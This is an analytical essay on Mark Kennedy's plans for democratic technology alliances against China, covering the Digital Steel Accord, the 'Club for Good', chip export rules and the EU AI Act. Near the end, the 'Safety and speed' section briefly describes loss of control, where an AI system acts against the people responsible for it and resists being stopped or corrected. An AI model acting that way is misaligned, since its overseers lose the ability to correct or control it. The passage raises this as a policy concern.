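# Mark Kennedy on technology alliances among democracies to counter China

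## Who is Mark Kennedy, and why does he think democracies must act together?

Mark Kennedy, born in 1957, is an American former congressman, business executive and university president who writes about economic and technological competition with China. He directs the Development Research Institute at New York University (NYU) and leads its Wahba Initiative for Strategic Competition. Early in his career he worked on acquisitions at the food company Pillsbury, and later held senior posts in department-store retailing. He represented Minnesota in the House of Representatives as a Republican from 2001 to 2007, lost a Senate race to Amy Klobuchar in 2006, and then led the University of North Dakota (2016–2019) and the University of Colorado system (2019–2021). During his first year in Congress, the House voted on keeping normal trade relations with China. Kennedy recalled in *Ten Steps to Win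 the AI Race* (2024) that at the time he shared the common belief that digital technology would help democracy and capitalism spread.

The Wilson Center (2023), a Washington think tank that Congress chartered in 1968, launched the initiative on 1 February 2023 as the Wahba Institute for Strategic Competition, with money from the Wahba Foundation. On 14 March 2025 President Trump ordered the centre cut back as far as the law allowed, as Bravender reported in *Trump orders cuts to DC think tank* (2025). Within three weeks about 130 employees were on leave, according to Reuters' *Trump administration shutters DC foreign policy think tank Wilson Center* (2025), and fellows had received termination notices, according to Bravender's *Inside Trump's takedown of a prominent DC think tank* (2025). The initiative relaunched at NYU on 25 September 2025. In *Strategic Competition at NYU* (2025), Kennedy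 justified the choice of the Development Research Institute by arguing that strategic competition and development are inseparable. He did not say why the initiative had left the Wilson Center. The centre's collapse is the obvious explanation, but this is an inference from the dates.

### Four terms

Kennedy writes about the AI stack, the layers an AI service needs: power, networks, chips, cloud computing, data, models, security and applications. A hospital that uses AI to read scans depends on all of them, and the suppliers may be in half a dozen countries. *The AI Stack*, a page on Kennedy's website, takes a wider view and lists six layers, which are compute, energy, capital, connectivity, governance and alliances. Anyone who counts alliances as a layer has already partly accepted that the technology needs allies.

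Interoperability is the ability of systems built under different owners or laws to work together without being identical. A phone on a Nokia network can call a phone on a Samsung network because both networks follow common standards. Export controls are laws that ban the sale of certain goods abroad or require a licence for it. The United States uses them to keep its most advanced AI chips from China. An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download and run because its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are publicly available. Examples include Llama, from the American company Meta, and the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek.

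### The diagnosis

Kennedy laid out his starting point at Harvard on 22 April 2025, in a speech to the Boston Global Forum, a policy organisation. The world is splitting into two digital systems, Kennedy argued in *AI Diplomacy in a Divided World* (2025), and there is no room for a third, because only the United States and China combine frontier models, advanced computing power and cloud services with global reach. He thought the United States was ahead. Most digital content and scientific research is in English, which he took to give American-aligned models a structural advantage. (This is a weak point. Chinese developers train on English text too.)

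The speech then set out five steps for American diplomacy:

1. Build one trusted alliance, with the EU, Britain, Japan and South Korea at its core and closer ties to India, Vietnam, Brazil and Kenya. European and American rules should interoperate; they need not converge.
2. Balance security with access. American rules then gave only 18 countries unrestricted access to advanced chips, which left out India, Israel and much of NATO. "Every country America excludes, China will include."
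3. Explore a trusted open model as an answer to DeepSeek.
4. Invest jointly in cloud services, computing power and training in Southeast Asia, Latin America and Africa.
5. Make AI part of foreign policy, development aid and coalition-building.

Brookings' *Making the case for a third AI technology stack* agrees with the claim that two powers, the United States and China, dominate the full stack, but treats the choice this leaves other countries as a problem to solve. The best American AI chips are made in factories in Taiwan that use Dutch lithography machines. If the American system is already an allied product, that is a better reason to keep allies close than most of those in the speech.

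Four months later, Kennedy turned the diagnosis into an argument about time in *Outrunning the Dragon Means Running Together* (2025). The paper opened a series on his proposed Digital Steel Accord, a narrow founding agreement on data and AI standards. Its title reworks the joke about two hikers and a bear, in which one hiker needs only to outrun the other. In Kennedy's version, the dragon is China, which can win without speeding up if democracies race each other.

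Kennedy blames divisions among democracies partly on protectionism, with governments favouring national champions and writing standards that shut out friends. He also blames the view that digital sovereignty means self-reliance at any cost. His example is the EU's AI Act, whose burdens he says helped drive European talent to America. While allies argue over small market shares, China lays fibre, installs 5G and sells smart-city systems in growing markets. These early installations become defaults that are "hard to dislodge" because they are built into a country's physical networks and ways of governing. If data from most of the world flows through Huawei, ZTE and similar suppliers, Kennedy expects Beijing to gain better training material for AI models, products closely fitted to local markets, and a near real-time view of communications and transactions.

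The last link is a loop in which users produce data, data improves the product, and the better product attracts more users. Kennedy implies this in August and comes closer to stating it later. In *Building an AI Stack the World Wants to Choose* (2025), he wrote that chips, cloud infrastructure and large models tend towards a few dominant suppliers because of scale, network effects, switching costs and "data gravity", the pull that large stores of data exert on the applications that use them. He was warning Washington against letting one group of American firms control the exported stack. A buyer in Jakarta may well notice that the same economics would give an American supplier the leverage Kennedy fears China having.

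Quarrels among allies matter less than Kennedy's August essay suggests. He treats a month of trade dispute as a month lost in Africa, but Ericsson and Nokia can bid in Nairobi while Brussels and Washington argue about tariffs. His argument about cost is stronger. Firms that face duplicate or contradictory rules at home build for smaller markets, and standards spread fastest when several big markets adopt them at once. Even so, he gives a different cause for the 5G defeat, one that involves loans that harmony among allies would not have supplied. In *America's AI Problem Isn't Technology—It's Thinking Too Transactionally* (2026), Kennedy wrote that the United States underestimated integrated systems deployed at scale, while China combined infrastructure, financing and deployment in one offer.

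### The 85 per cent

Kennedy concedes that even perfect coordination among the allies might fail, "because 85% of the world's population and landmass lies outside our alliance". China does not need to persuade Washington, Brussels or Tokyo if it can build communications networks in Lagos, Jakarta, Hanoi, São Paulo, Cairo, Riyadh and Nairobi.

He does not say who belongs to the alliance. If it means NATO, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand, the population figure is right: United Nations estimates for 2025 give those countries about 1.2 billion of the world's 8.2 billion people, just under 15 per cent. But the land figure is wrong for that membership, because the United States, Canada and Australia alone cover about 18 per cent of the world's land, and the whole group covers nearly a quarter.

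The population figure also counts China, with 17 per cent of humanity, and India, with 18 per cent, on the other side. But China does not have to win its own market, and Kennedy wanted "tighter bonds" with India in April. Without China and Russia, the contested share falls to about two-thirds of the world's people, and counting India as a partner lowers it to just under half. The point still holds, because that is an enormous population and much of the world's growth in users will come from it. But population is a poor measure of a market. The same group of allies produces more than half of the world's output at market exchange rates, and if they pooled their demand they would be a very large customer for whatever they chose to build.

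### Does infrastructure lock countries in?

Replacing Huawei equipment is slow and expensive, partly because early 5G runs on top of the existing 4G network, so an operator that changes supplier for one often has to change both. In July 2020, Britain gave operators until the end of 2027 to remove Huawei from their 5G networks, and ministers expected this to delay the rollout by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion. The United States has committed about $5 billion to help mostly small, rural carriers replace Huawei and ZTE equipment. Germany, which Kennedy cites as a country still using Huawei, agreed with its operators in 2024 to remove the company from the core of their 5G networks by the end of 2026, with a 2029 deadline for the software that manages the rest.

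The costs are real, but these governments accepted them. Kennedy himself gives another counterexample in *The AI Systems Race Runs Through India* (2026). After the 2020 border clash, India kept Huawei out of 5G trials and core networks by requiring operators to buy from trusted vendors, and Samsung, Ericsson and Nokia expanded in its place. He presents this as a success for security with choice, but it also shows a large country changing course when a new generation of equipment gave it the chance. Britain, Germany and India have money or market size, and all three had a strong security motive. Kenya or Zambia, with less money and perhaps an outstanding Chinese loan on the network, would find it harder to switch. The lock-in claim is therefore strongest for the countries Kennedy worries about, though he has not shown that it holds for them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Assuring Intelligence*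 similarly warns that procurement over three years will create dependencies lasting a generation, but this is also a forecast.

It is also unclear which layer of technology locks a country in to a supplier. A country with Chinese radio masts can still use an American cloud or an American AI model. Kennedy accepts this in a later essay, *America Just Entered the AI Systems Race* (2026). Many target countries already have networks containing parts that the United States does not trust, and he wants American suppliers to work in them anyway, with security built into the design. If that can work, a country's default supplier in one layer need not determine its suppliers in the others.

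Models may be the easiest layer to change. In *How will OpenAI compete?*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans sees no known way for one AI company to gain a lead that rivals could never match, and no network effects like those that protected Windows or Instagram. He allows that this could change if models learned continuously from use, or if private data turned out to give an advantage of scale. Evans is writing about companies, and a state that controls finance, cables and cloud services together might be able to keep customers in ways that a company cannot. Still, his doubt applies directly to the loop that Kennedy's argument depends on.

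### Does the data reach Chinese AI developers?

Kennedy writes that the danger "isn't hypothetical" and cites Huawei equipment in Germany's networks and a huge Huawei billboard he saw in Rome's Piazza Navona. These examples show that Huawei is present in Europe, but they don't show data being sent anywhere.

Better evidence exists, though most of it concerns spying. In January 2018 the French newspaper *Le Monde* reported that computers in the African Union's headquarters, which China had paid for, had sent their contents to servers in Shanghai every night for five years. Beijing denied it. Chinese law also obliges companies to assist the intelligence services, so the absence of a proven case is only limited reassurance. However, British specialists who spent years examining Huawei's code found serious security defects, and in 2019 their oversight board reported that Britain's cyber security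 agency did not attribute the defects to Chinese state interference.

The best case that foreign data helps train Chinese AI comes from face recognition. In 2018 the Chinese company CloudWalk agreed to build a national system for Zimbabwe, and press reports said that images of Zimbabweans would go to China to improve the software's handling of darker faces. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2023), Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman found that face-recognition firms in China that won contracts with access to rich government surveillance data went on to produce more new software, including software for commercial customers. It is therefore plausible that images from a foreign government's cameras could also improve a Chinese company's products.

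It does not extend easily to telephone networks. The local operator runs the equipment, and most internet traffic is now encrypted, so a supplier with secret access would mainly learn who contacted whom and when. That information is valuable to an intelligence service but of little use for training a language model. The companies that run the applications are the ones that see what people type, and on a Huawei network in Lagos those are often Google and Meta. Chinese applications do collect such material. South Korea's privacy regulator found in April 2025 that DeepSeek's app had sent users' prompts, without their consent, to a cloud company linked to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. But a bank that downloads DeepSeek's open-weight model and runs it on its own machines sends nothing back, so Kennedy's claim in his Harvard speech that the company ties its users to Chinese infrastructure does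 not apply to every user. The downloaded model can still contain the censorship he complains of.

Kennedy's argument about data is stronger where a Chinese company runs the cloud, the cameras or the application than where it has only sold the network, but he does not distinguish between these cases.

### From a two-way race to a "systems race"

In April 2025 Kennedy called the rivalry "a contest of systems", by which he chiefly meant a contest over whose rules and values would prevail, and he thought the United States was the favorite to win. By the end of the year he was gloomier. The Michael Dukakis Institute's *Mark Kennedy on the Four Arenas of the US-China Tech Race* summarizes an interview he gave to Goldman Sachs in December, in which he divided the contest into four arenas. He put the United States ahead in invention and China ahead in putting technology to use and in installing it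 abroad, and he said China was also making strides towards self-sufficiency. He expected a split result, in which American firms might still develop the most advanced technology while Chinese firms led in what the world installs.

Kennedy's 2026 essays build on that split. "System" now means the whole package a country can buy, including financing, construction and maintenance. Kennedy says the contest depends on deployment in what he calls the global middle, the countries in Asia, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America that have yet to settle on a supplier. He illustrates this with Kodak, where he interned in 1982 and a colleague asked whether he was a project thinker or a process thinker. Kennedy argues that Kodak prospered as a system of film, processing and distribution, and declined once it began to manage products one at a time. He thinks the American government is making the same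 mistake by assembling its technology exports deal by deal.

By June 2026, Kennedy was arguing in his contribution to Kennedy, Larres and Ziemba's *360° View* (2026) that strategic competition as a whole "has evolved into a systems race", a phrase that now covered critical minerals, energy and factories as well as AI. Mark Kennedy's *Media Archives*, the index to his commentary, extends it further, to the systems that shape "power, prosperity, freedom, and trust". It is hard to say when a side has lost a contest this broad, so the claim is difficult to test. The June piece still describes "two competing blocs" that remain interdependent. The larger change is in what Kennedy asks of the allies. At Harvard, their main task was to keep their rules compatible and stay inside the American camp. A year later, he also wanted their companies, their capital markets and their capacity to build.

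## What rules would the allies share, and who could join?

The Digital Steel Accord would start with two subjects: data flows between countries that trust each other, and provenance, meaning watermarks and similar technical marks that show whether a picture, recording or text came from an AI system. Kennedy (2025), in *Different Histories, Different Rules*, called these "strategic essentials" on which the United States and the EU should agree, even though they will "never converge on every rulebook".

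Kennedy's fullest account of the shared rules is *Who Writes the Digital Rules, Wins the Future*, written with Keith Rockwell, a former spokesman for the World Trade Organization (WTO). Kennedy and Rockwell (2025) want data to circulate freely among allies but stay out of authoritarian hands, and they want common standards for authenticating AI content. Commitments on cybersecurity and telecom suppliers could later grow from that "kernel of interoperability."

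### Why start small?

Kennedy traces American rules to a revolt against a king and to settlers who had fled state churches and guilds, and European rules to fascism, communism and state surveillance. Americans therefore tend to regulate after harm occurs, through agencies and lawsuits, while Europeans tend to regulate before it does. Kennedy (2025) gives examples of this split in *Answering Today's Biggest Digital Questions*. The EU has one privacy law for everybody, with fines of up to 4 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue, while the United States has separate laws for health records, for children and for the residents of states such as California. EU law also makes large platforms curb illegal content, while American law shields them from liability for what their users post. Kennedy calls both approaches "defensible".

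Part of that comparison is out of date. Kennedy described American AI policy as voluntary guidance, but two weeks later California enacted SB 53, which requires transparency from the developers of the most advanced models. New York's law adds incident reporting, and Illinois has passed the first American law to require independent safety audits, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *How Wide is the Atlantic?*.

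The other reason for modesty is the record at the WTO. In July 2024, 82 members agreed on a text about electronic commerce, but only after negotiators removed the provisions on free data flows, local storage of data and forced transfer of source code. The United States withdrew anyway, and opposition from India and South Africa has stalled the agreement. Kennedy and Rockwell still like its structure because countries and issues can be added later. They think a deal between Washington and Brussels would draw in Japan, Singapore, Australia and Chile, and that a broad agreement is unlikely without one.

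They cite the Data Privacy Framework of 2023, which lets companies send Europeans' personal data to the United States, as evidence that such a deal is possible. The precedent is shaky because the EU's top court struck down both of the framework's predecessors, and the current version depends on American oversight bodies. In January 2025 the Trump administration removed three members of one of these bodies, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, and the GW Regulatory Studies Center reports that the resulting dispute has reached the Supreme Court.

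Provenance of AI-generated content looks easier, and may not need an accord. The EU's AI Act already requires providers to mark AI-generated content, and the grace period for systems on the market before August 2026 ended on 2 December. A company that builds the marking for Europe can use it everywhere. Kennedy notes that the big American platforms have already adapted to European privacy law.

### Is the accord a new Coal and Steel Community?

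The name suggests the European Coal and Steel Community, which France, West Germany, Italy and the Benelux countries founded in 1951 and which grew into the EU. Kennedy doesn't draw the comparison in the essay that introduces the accord. He comes closest near the end of *Today's Front Line of Freedom is Digital* (2025), a speech he gave in South Carolina, where he says, "Steel once bound free nations. Now silicon must."

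Kennedy's accord, like the European Coal and Steel Community, would start in a narrow field and is meant to expand. But the Community's six founding governments gave a common authority the power to run coal and steel policy, and Kennedy proposes no such authority. HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, considers that transfer of power a key factor in building trust between the six. The Community also joined recent enemies, while Kennedy's accord would unite friends against a rival.

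(Kennedy calls his series of essays on the accord "Toward a Trusted Tech Alliance". The Trusted Tech Alliance that Microsoft, Ericsson, Nokia and other companies launched in February 2026 is a separate venture.)

### The Club for Good

An accord does not by itself give governments a strong reason to sign it. Kennedy offered a reason in October 2025 in *A Framework for Trusted Openness in the Digital Age*, an essay for NYU DRI, the institute he directs.

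Kennedy wants democracies to treat interoperability as what economists call a club good, something many people can use at once without using it up, but whose owners can shut people out. Subscription television is a common example, since an extra viewer costs the broadcaster nothing but the broadcaster can block anyone who doesn't pay. He argues that authoritarian states can now draw on open markets, technologies and data sets abroad while keeping their own closed.

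The club would work like this:

1. Members' systems work together. Data can move between them, and members recognise each other's privacy rules and AI certificates and share standards for secure cloud services.
2. In return, members accept reciprocity and transparency, and align their rules on privacy, AI safety testing, cloud security and export controls.
3. A country's access to advanced chips, large cloud services, frontier AI models and secure business software depends on how far it has committed itself to those rules.
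4. Countries that stay out lose that privileged access, so membership becomes "a competitive necessity".

The third step matters most. Mutual recognition of privacy certificates will not persuade Kenya's finance ministry to support joining, but access to chips might. Chips are not a club good, however, because a processor sold to Kenya cannot also go to Japan, and members would compete for them whenever supply ran short. Interoperability is also hard to restrict to members, since anyone can read a published technical standard and build to it, and Chinese companies helped write the standards for 5G. Members can withhold anything that needs their approval, such as a certificate, a data transfer or an export licence, but not an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. In practice, the Club for Good would be an export-control system with rewards attached. That may still be a good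 idea, but it would be messier than the textbook definition of a club good suggests.

The size of the group is also a problem. The theory of clubs, which the economist James Buchanan set out in 1965, is largely about when to stop admitting people, since a swimming club, for example, gets worse as it fills up. But a network usually gets better as it grows, so every exclusion leaves the members worse off. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) describes economy ministers and treasury secretaries pushing for trustworthy AI agents in global trade and finance. A system for that purpose without China, the world's largest exporter of goods, would miss much of the trade.

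Kennedy had warned at Harvard that China would include every country America excluded. Within days of proposing the club, Kennedy (2025) wrote in *Building Digital Trust Together* that democracies could help to expand digital access "without strings attached", even though the club consists of conditions for its members.

### What he takes from existing schemes

Kennedy wants to knit together several schemes and add what he thinks they lack, which is excludability, reciprocity and incentives. The main ones are:

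- **Data Free Flow with Trust**, which Japan proposed in 2019 and took to the G20. Kennedy takes its principle that data should flow where safeguards exist. It binds nobody.
- **The Global CBPR Forum**, short for cross-border privacy rules. It grew out of a scheme of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation group and offers a ready-made system of certification, though it certifies companies, not countries.
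- **The Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA)**, which Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed in 2020. It has separate modules on subjects such as AI and electronic invoicing, a model for rules that can grow piece by piece.
- **The G7 Hiroshima Process**, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023.
- **The Clean Network**, a State Department campaign of 2020 to keep Chinese suppliers out of telecom networks, cloud services, app stores and undersea cables.

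Only the Clean Network aimed from the start to keep China out. China applied to join DEPA in November 2021, and a group that judged applicants only by the rules they were willing to sign would have to consider China too.

Kennedy calls the club "not a finished blueprint" and lists what he has yet to settle. He asks whether it should admit only established democracies or also emerging economies that are willing to align, how many tiers it should have, and how a country would move up. He also asks whether a permanent secretariat, a rotating group of members, or the parties to a set of separate agreements would write the standards and keep them current. Other open questions are how members would stop sensitive technology from leaking without burdening everyone, and how the club would connect with EU regulation. Eight months later, in *Trusted Interdependence and Operational Sovereignty*, Kennedy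 (2026) was still asking a roundtable what governance structures and safeguards allies would need before they agreed to scale up together. His filing to the US Commerce Department proposes criteria for trusted partners, but for an export programme rather than the club.

### An illustration: what would joining cost?

This example uses an imaginary country and invented figures. The government wants computing and AI services for hospitals, schools and the tax office over ten years. A Chinese company offers them for $300 million. The American package costs $400 million and requires club membership, which adds $60 million for a privacy regulator, AI testing, cloud audits and export-control staff. Because the American package comes with better chips and models, the government values its services at $600 million, compared with $450 million for the Chinese services.

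The American offer is worth 600 − 400 − 60 = $140 million to the country, and the Chinese offer is worth 450 − 300 = $150 million. The government therefore buys the Chinese technology, although the American technology is better and the government would have chosen it if there were no compliance cost. In general, a country joins only if the extra value of the club's technology exceeds the extra price plus the cost of compliance.

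The club could change the result by accepting the country's existing privacy law as good enough. If that halved the compliance bill, the American offer's net value would rise to $170 million and it would win. A cheaper loan would have the same effect. But if a free open-weight model raised the value of the Chinese package to $520 million, the American offer would lose even with no compliance costs, netting $200 million against $220 million for the Chinese package. Tiered access is a strong incentive only while the technology the club offers is clearly better than what a country can get elsewhere.

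The arithmetic leaves out diplomatic pressure, fear of espionage and the advantage of playing the two bidders off against each other. It also assumes the country must choose one package, though the country might prefer to combine Chinese radio masts with an American cloud.

### Democracy or conduct: the case of Vietnam

Kennedy usually speaks of democracies but does not limit membership to them. *Building Digital Trust Together* refers to "democracies and trusted partners", and *Trusted Technology Alliances*, on his website, refers to "democratic and trusted nations".

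Kennedy's partners extend beyond democracies to Vietnam, where the Communist Party permits no rivals. Asialink's *Can Vietnam's powerful new leadership deliver its development goals?* describes the party's general secretary, Tô Lâm, as the country's most powerful leader since Ho Chi Minh. Kennedy spoke with the party's Central Theoretical Council in Hanoi in September 2024, and at Harvard the following April he named Vietnam as a partner. On 28 October 2025, at a London meeting the Boston Global Forum helped host, he addressed Tô Lâm about Vietnam's plan for an AI-enabled government that would serve citizens round the clock.

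In NYU DRI's text of his *Address to Tô Lâm, Vietnam's National Leader* (2025), Kennedy said that trust, not "geography or ideology," would define the most powerful alliances, and that trust meant reliable partners who build and govern technology responsibly. He discussed combining American cloud and chip capacity with Vietnamese talent, and said that Vietnam's "clear civilian focus" would make more cooperation possible. He did not mention democracy or one-party rule.

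This is a lenient test of conduct. In the same speech he imagined every citizen dealing with the state through an "intelligent, trusted digital companion". Two weeks earlier he had asked whether new technologies would empower citizens or monitor them, and in a country without independent courts or a free press, the companion could do both. In December, Kennedy wrote that American export rules should "prevent exports to systems of repression". He has not said whether that includes Vietnam. Vietnam imprisons people for what they write on Facebook, so a strict reading would rule it out. A looser reading would bar sales to the police but allow sales to hospitals and banks.

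Vietnam would also have struggled to meet the technical conditions when Kennedy spoke in London. Its 2018 cybersecurity law, replaced in July 2026, let the authorities demand user data from online companies and make some of them store it in the country, which conflicts with free data flows. Reuters also reported in November 2025 that Huawei and ZTE had won contracts to supply 5G equipment in Vietnam.

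Kennedy described Vietnam's position more carefully at Harvard on 3 November 2025. In *From Reconciliation to Renewal*, Kennedy (2025) placed it in a "neutral middle" with Indonesia, Thailand, Malaysia and Singapore, separate from core allies such as Japan and Australia. He wanted it to preserve its "technological sovereignty", chiefly meaning independence from Chinese companies, and he called for American trade and investment as an incentive alongside the pressure of tariffs. But he also said that allies and trusted partners must shape the rules together. On this evidence, a member need not be a democracy, and the most important requirement is to keep a distance from Beijing. That is an old and defensible kind of alliance, but it is hard to reconcile with his description of the contest as freedom against control.

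Vietnam may not want to choose anyway. At the same London meeting, Alex Pentland, a computer scientist at MIT, advised Tô Lâm to follow neither the American nor the Chinese model, according to Boston Global Forum's *Professor Alex Pentland Advises Secretary General Tô Lâm* (2025).

### The dispute over the EU's AI Act

If European and American rules were interoperable, as Kennedy wants, a company that had passed a safety test in one market would not have to repeat it in the other. The Bennett School's *AIxGeo Plural Pragmatism Report* (2026), from Cambridge, independently supports the underlying idea that different institutions can achieve similar results, which it calls "functional equivalence". The EU, for instance, relies on legal compliance to reduce bias in AI, while the Southeast Asian group ASEAN relies on voluntary standards and notices to users. But the report also warns that a binary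 view of AI governance could exclude billions of people from the technology's benefits, so it supports Kennedy's case for interoperable rules more than his proposal for a club of allies.

Kennedy's complaint that the AI Act helped drive talent to America is weaker. His August 2025 essay gives no figures for it. He recalled that European colleagues at the Paris AI summit readily acknowledged Europe's part in American AI success, but this shows only that Europeans work in American AI and doesn't explain why they left.

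The AI Act's dates count against Kennedy's claim. The EU published the Act in July 2024. When Kennedy wrote, the bans on certain practices had applied for about six months and the duties on makers of general-purpose models for twelve days, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The rules for high-risk systems, which require most of the testing and paperwork, still do not apply. Fear of future rules may have driven some people away, but the movement began before the Act. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness found that close to 30 per cent of the billion-dollar start-ups founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021 had moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. Draghi did blame regulation, along with scarce venture capital and a fragmented market, so Kennedy may be right about European rules in general but wrong about the AI Act.

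On its *AI Act* page, the European Commission argues that people will not trust AI without such rules. For example, a rejected job applicant often cannot find out why a system turned her down, and the Commission considers existing law insufficient for such cases. The Act concentrates on uses such as sorting CVs, scoring exams and assisting surgery, and leaves most AI systems alone. It bans nine practices, including social scoring. In *The EU's AI Power Play*, Csernatoni (2025) adds that loosening the rules would risk eroding democratic oversight and the EU's credibility as a rule-maker. She thinks Europe should respond to its technological weakness by investing more and building its own digital infrastructure, which is also the aim of its sovereign cloud plans.

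The EU has since made some concessions. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It postpones the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. One reason is that companies had no technical standards to follow. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk AI. The Omnibus also adds a ban, in force this month, on apps that generate fake nude images of people without their consent.

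Critics of the Act wanted bigger changes. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real", because they mostly delay the rules. The delay could help Kennedy's project, since it is easier to align two sets of rules before companies have spent money complying with either. Mark Scott, an analyst who writes for Tech Policy Press, reports that many policymakers say in private that more unites the two sides on technology than divides them, but he thinks distrust is too deep for either side to admit it in public.

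### Safety and speed

Kennedy makes AI safety testing a condition of full access to the club's technology. He has also urged democracies to stop holding technology back until it is perfect, and instead to make it "safe enough to scale, then iterate", provided that democratic safeguards remain. These positions are compatible if "safe enough" is defined, but he hasn't defined it. He also doesn't say what the tests should look for, who would run them, or what would happen to a member whose leading company failed them.

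Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a more concrete plan for an American-led standards body that would work closely with other democracies. Brookings considers the proposal self-serving but wise, and argues that governments should accept it and make the standards enforceable. Kennedy's club would need a similar arrangement.

"Then iterate" is sensible advice for a translation app, whose developer can fix a mistake next week, but not for a technology that could fail irreversibly. Some researchers fear that advanced AI could fail in this way, and argue that competition makes such a failure more likely. In a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, rival teams gain speed by skimping on safety, and the danger rises the more each team minds losing to another. Kennedy's warnings about China give everyone more reason to mind losing. But much of the race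 he describes is about laying cables and opening data centres, where speed carries no such danger. Allies with a secure joint lead could also slow their work on the most advanced AI without falling behind, though he does not make that argument.

In his essays and speeches on the accord and the club, Kennedy also does not discuss loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop or correct it. He comes closest in *Engineering Trust in a Divided Digital World* (2025), where he worries that a foreign power might control the AI that operates cranes, cars and power grids on its own. He writes that open societies must know "who holds the remote", and his remedies are verified chips, signed software and back-up suppliers. A model from a trusted American company, running on verified chips in an allied data centre, could meet all those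 requirements and still behave in ways its makers never intended. Tô Lâm has been more explicit about human control of AI. VOV World, Vietnam's state broadcaster, reports that he put human responsibility for grave security decisions, including those involving AI, first among the standards Vietnam should promote.

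## What would the allies build, finance and sell together?

Advanced chips are the most valuable thing the Club for Good could offer its members, and the United States already decides who may buy them. At Harvard in April 2025, Kennedy attacked the Framework for AI Diffusion because it gave only 18 countries unrestricted access. The Biden administration had published the rule five days before leaving office. It set quotas for a second group of more than 140 countries and shut out a third that included China and Russia.

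Kennedy (2025) had gone through the details that January in *America's AI Strategy*. The quotas treated India and Tuvalu the same. Seventeen EU countries were in the middle group, so a French cloud company would have faced limits on serving its own neighbours. American cloud companies had to keep at least half of their computing power at home and could place no more than 7 per cent in any one middle-group country. Kennedy counted 22 NATO members outside the top group, including Poland, though the correct number is 19. The Washington think tank CSIS agreed in *The AI Diffusion Framework* that Poland and the Baltic states would feel slighted, "and bitterly so".

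Kennedy would have kept much of the rule, including worldwide licensing of advanced chips, the vetting of data centres and limits on exporting the parameters of closed models. He wanted to remove the quotas and geographic caps, perhaps replacing them with reporting requirements, and to give middle-group countries a way to earn promotion.

In May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to start, the Trump administration announced that it would drop the rule, so companies never had to comply. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally repealed it on 19 November 2026 and also ended the worldwide licence requirement. American policy towards Poland and India is therefore now looser than Kennedy had asked for.

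For some other countries it is tighter, because the November rule adds two controls:

1. Exporters need a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere in the world that will rent out large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo.
2. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher than normal risk that the chips will end up somewhere else. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if they meet reporting requirements.

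(The rule refers to "Super Intelligence", or SI, where older ones had AI, because a presidential order changed the official term. The export programme described below has changed its name in the same way.)

In January 2025 Kennedy listed Brazil, Indonesia and Singapore among the countries that strict rules could push towards China. The exemption also lets Microsoft fill a data centre in Jakarta without the licence that an Indonesian company needs.

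### Smuggling and rented chips

The argument for the new controls is that chip smuggling moves to countries the existing controls don't cover. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank in Washington, wrote that smuggling appeared in Southeast Asia after the Biden administration imposed controls on Central Asia and the Middle East in 2023. It expected new controls to shift the trade again, perhaps to India, other parts of Asia or Latin America, until officials tired of "whack-a-mole" and returned to something like three groups of countries. Eighteen months later, Washington added four Southeast Asian countries and one Latin American country to its list.

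Kennedy's warning that China will include every country America excludes is also less true of chips than of phone masts. CSIS judged that Huawei could not replace American chips in the short term, because it was at least one or two generations behind in both performance and manufacturing capacity. A country that could not get enough Nvidia chips in 2025 would mostly have had fewer chips instead of buying Huawei's. His argument about the longer run is better. Each sale that American firms lose reduces their research budgets, and if a Chinese rival makes the sale instead, the rival has more to spend on research.

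In his later filing to the Commerce Department, Kennedy accepted that a partner's laws and the risk of diversion should affect what it can buy. That is sensible, but reporting requirements work best when buyers are honest. A quota is crude, but it limits how much a government can lose if the reports are false. A Chinese developer can also misuse a chip without smuggling it, by renting time on one in Malaysia. Kennedy supported limits on cloud services for this reason in January 2025, so he would presumably welcome the first of the November controls.

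Washington has made its case harder to explain. Since January 2026, the same bureau has considered applications to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case, subject to security requirements (*Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). A Brazilian minister could reasonably ask why Brazil needs to be monitored to keep chips out of China when exporters can apply to sell them there.

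### Kennedy's filing on the export programme

The American AI Exports Program is supposed to help sell other countries the technology that export controls don't restrict. President Trump ordered its creation in July 2025, and that October the International Trade Administration (2025), the part of the Commerce Department that promotes exports, asked the public how it should work. Kennedy responded for his initiative on 13 December. The agency's rules, published the following spring in *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), show how much of his advice it took.

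Kennedy (2025), in *America AI Exports Program Comments*, wanted the stack's "networking" to cover fibre, undersea cables and their landing stations, links between data centres, radio spectrum and the security of core networks. He also wanted packages to deal with power supply and running costs, because a data centre is of little use on an unreliable grid. His colleague Botting (2025), in *America's AI Export Strategy*, had made the telecoms argument in September, adding that a government without an American offer might buy the "pipes" from China. The agency included networking in the hardware layer but let bidders choose whether to describe energy, telecoms and fibre. This probably attracted more bidders, but it left buyers to arrange whatever the bidders omitted, which Kennedy says Chinese suppliers do for them.

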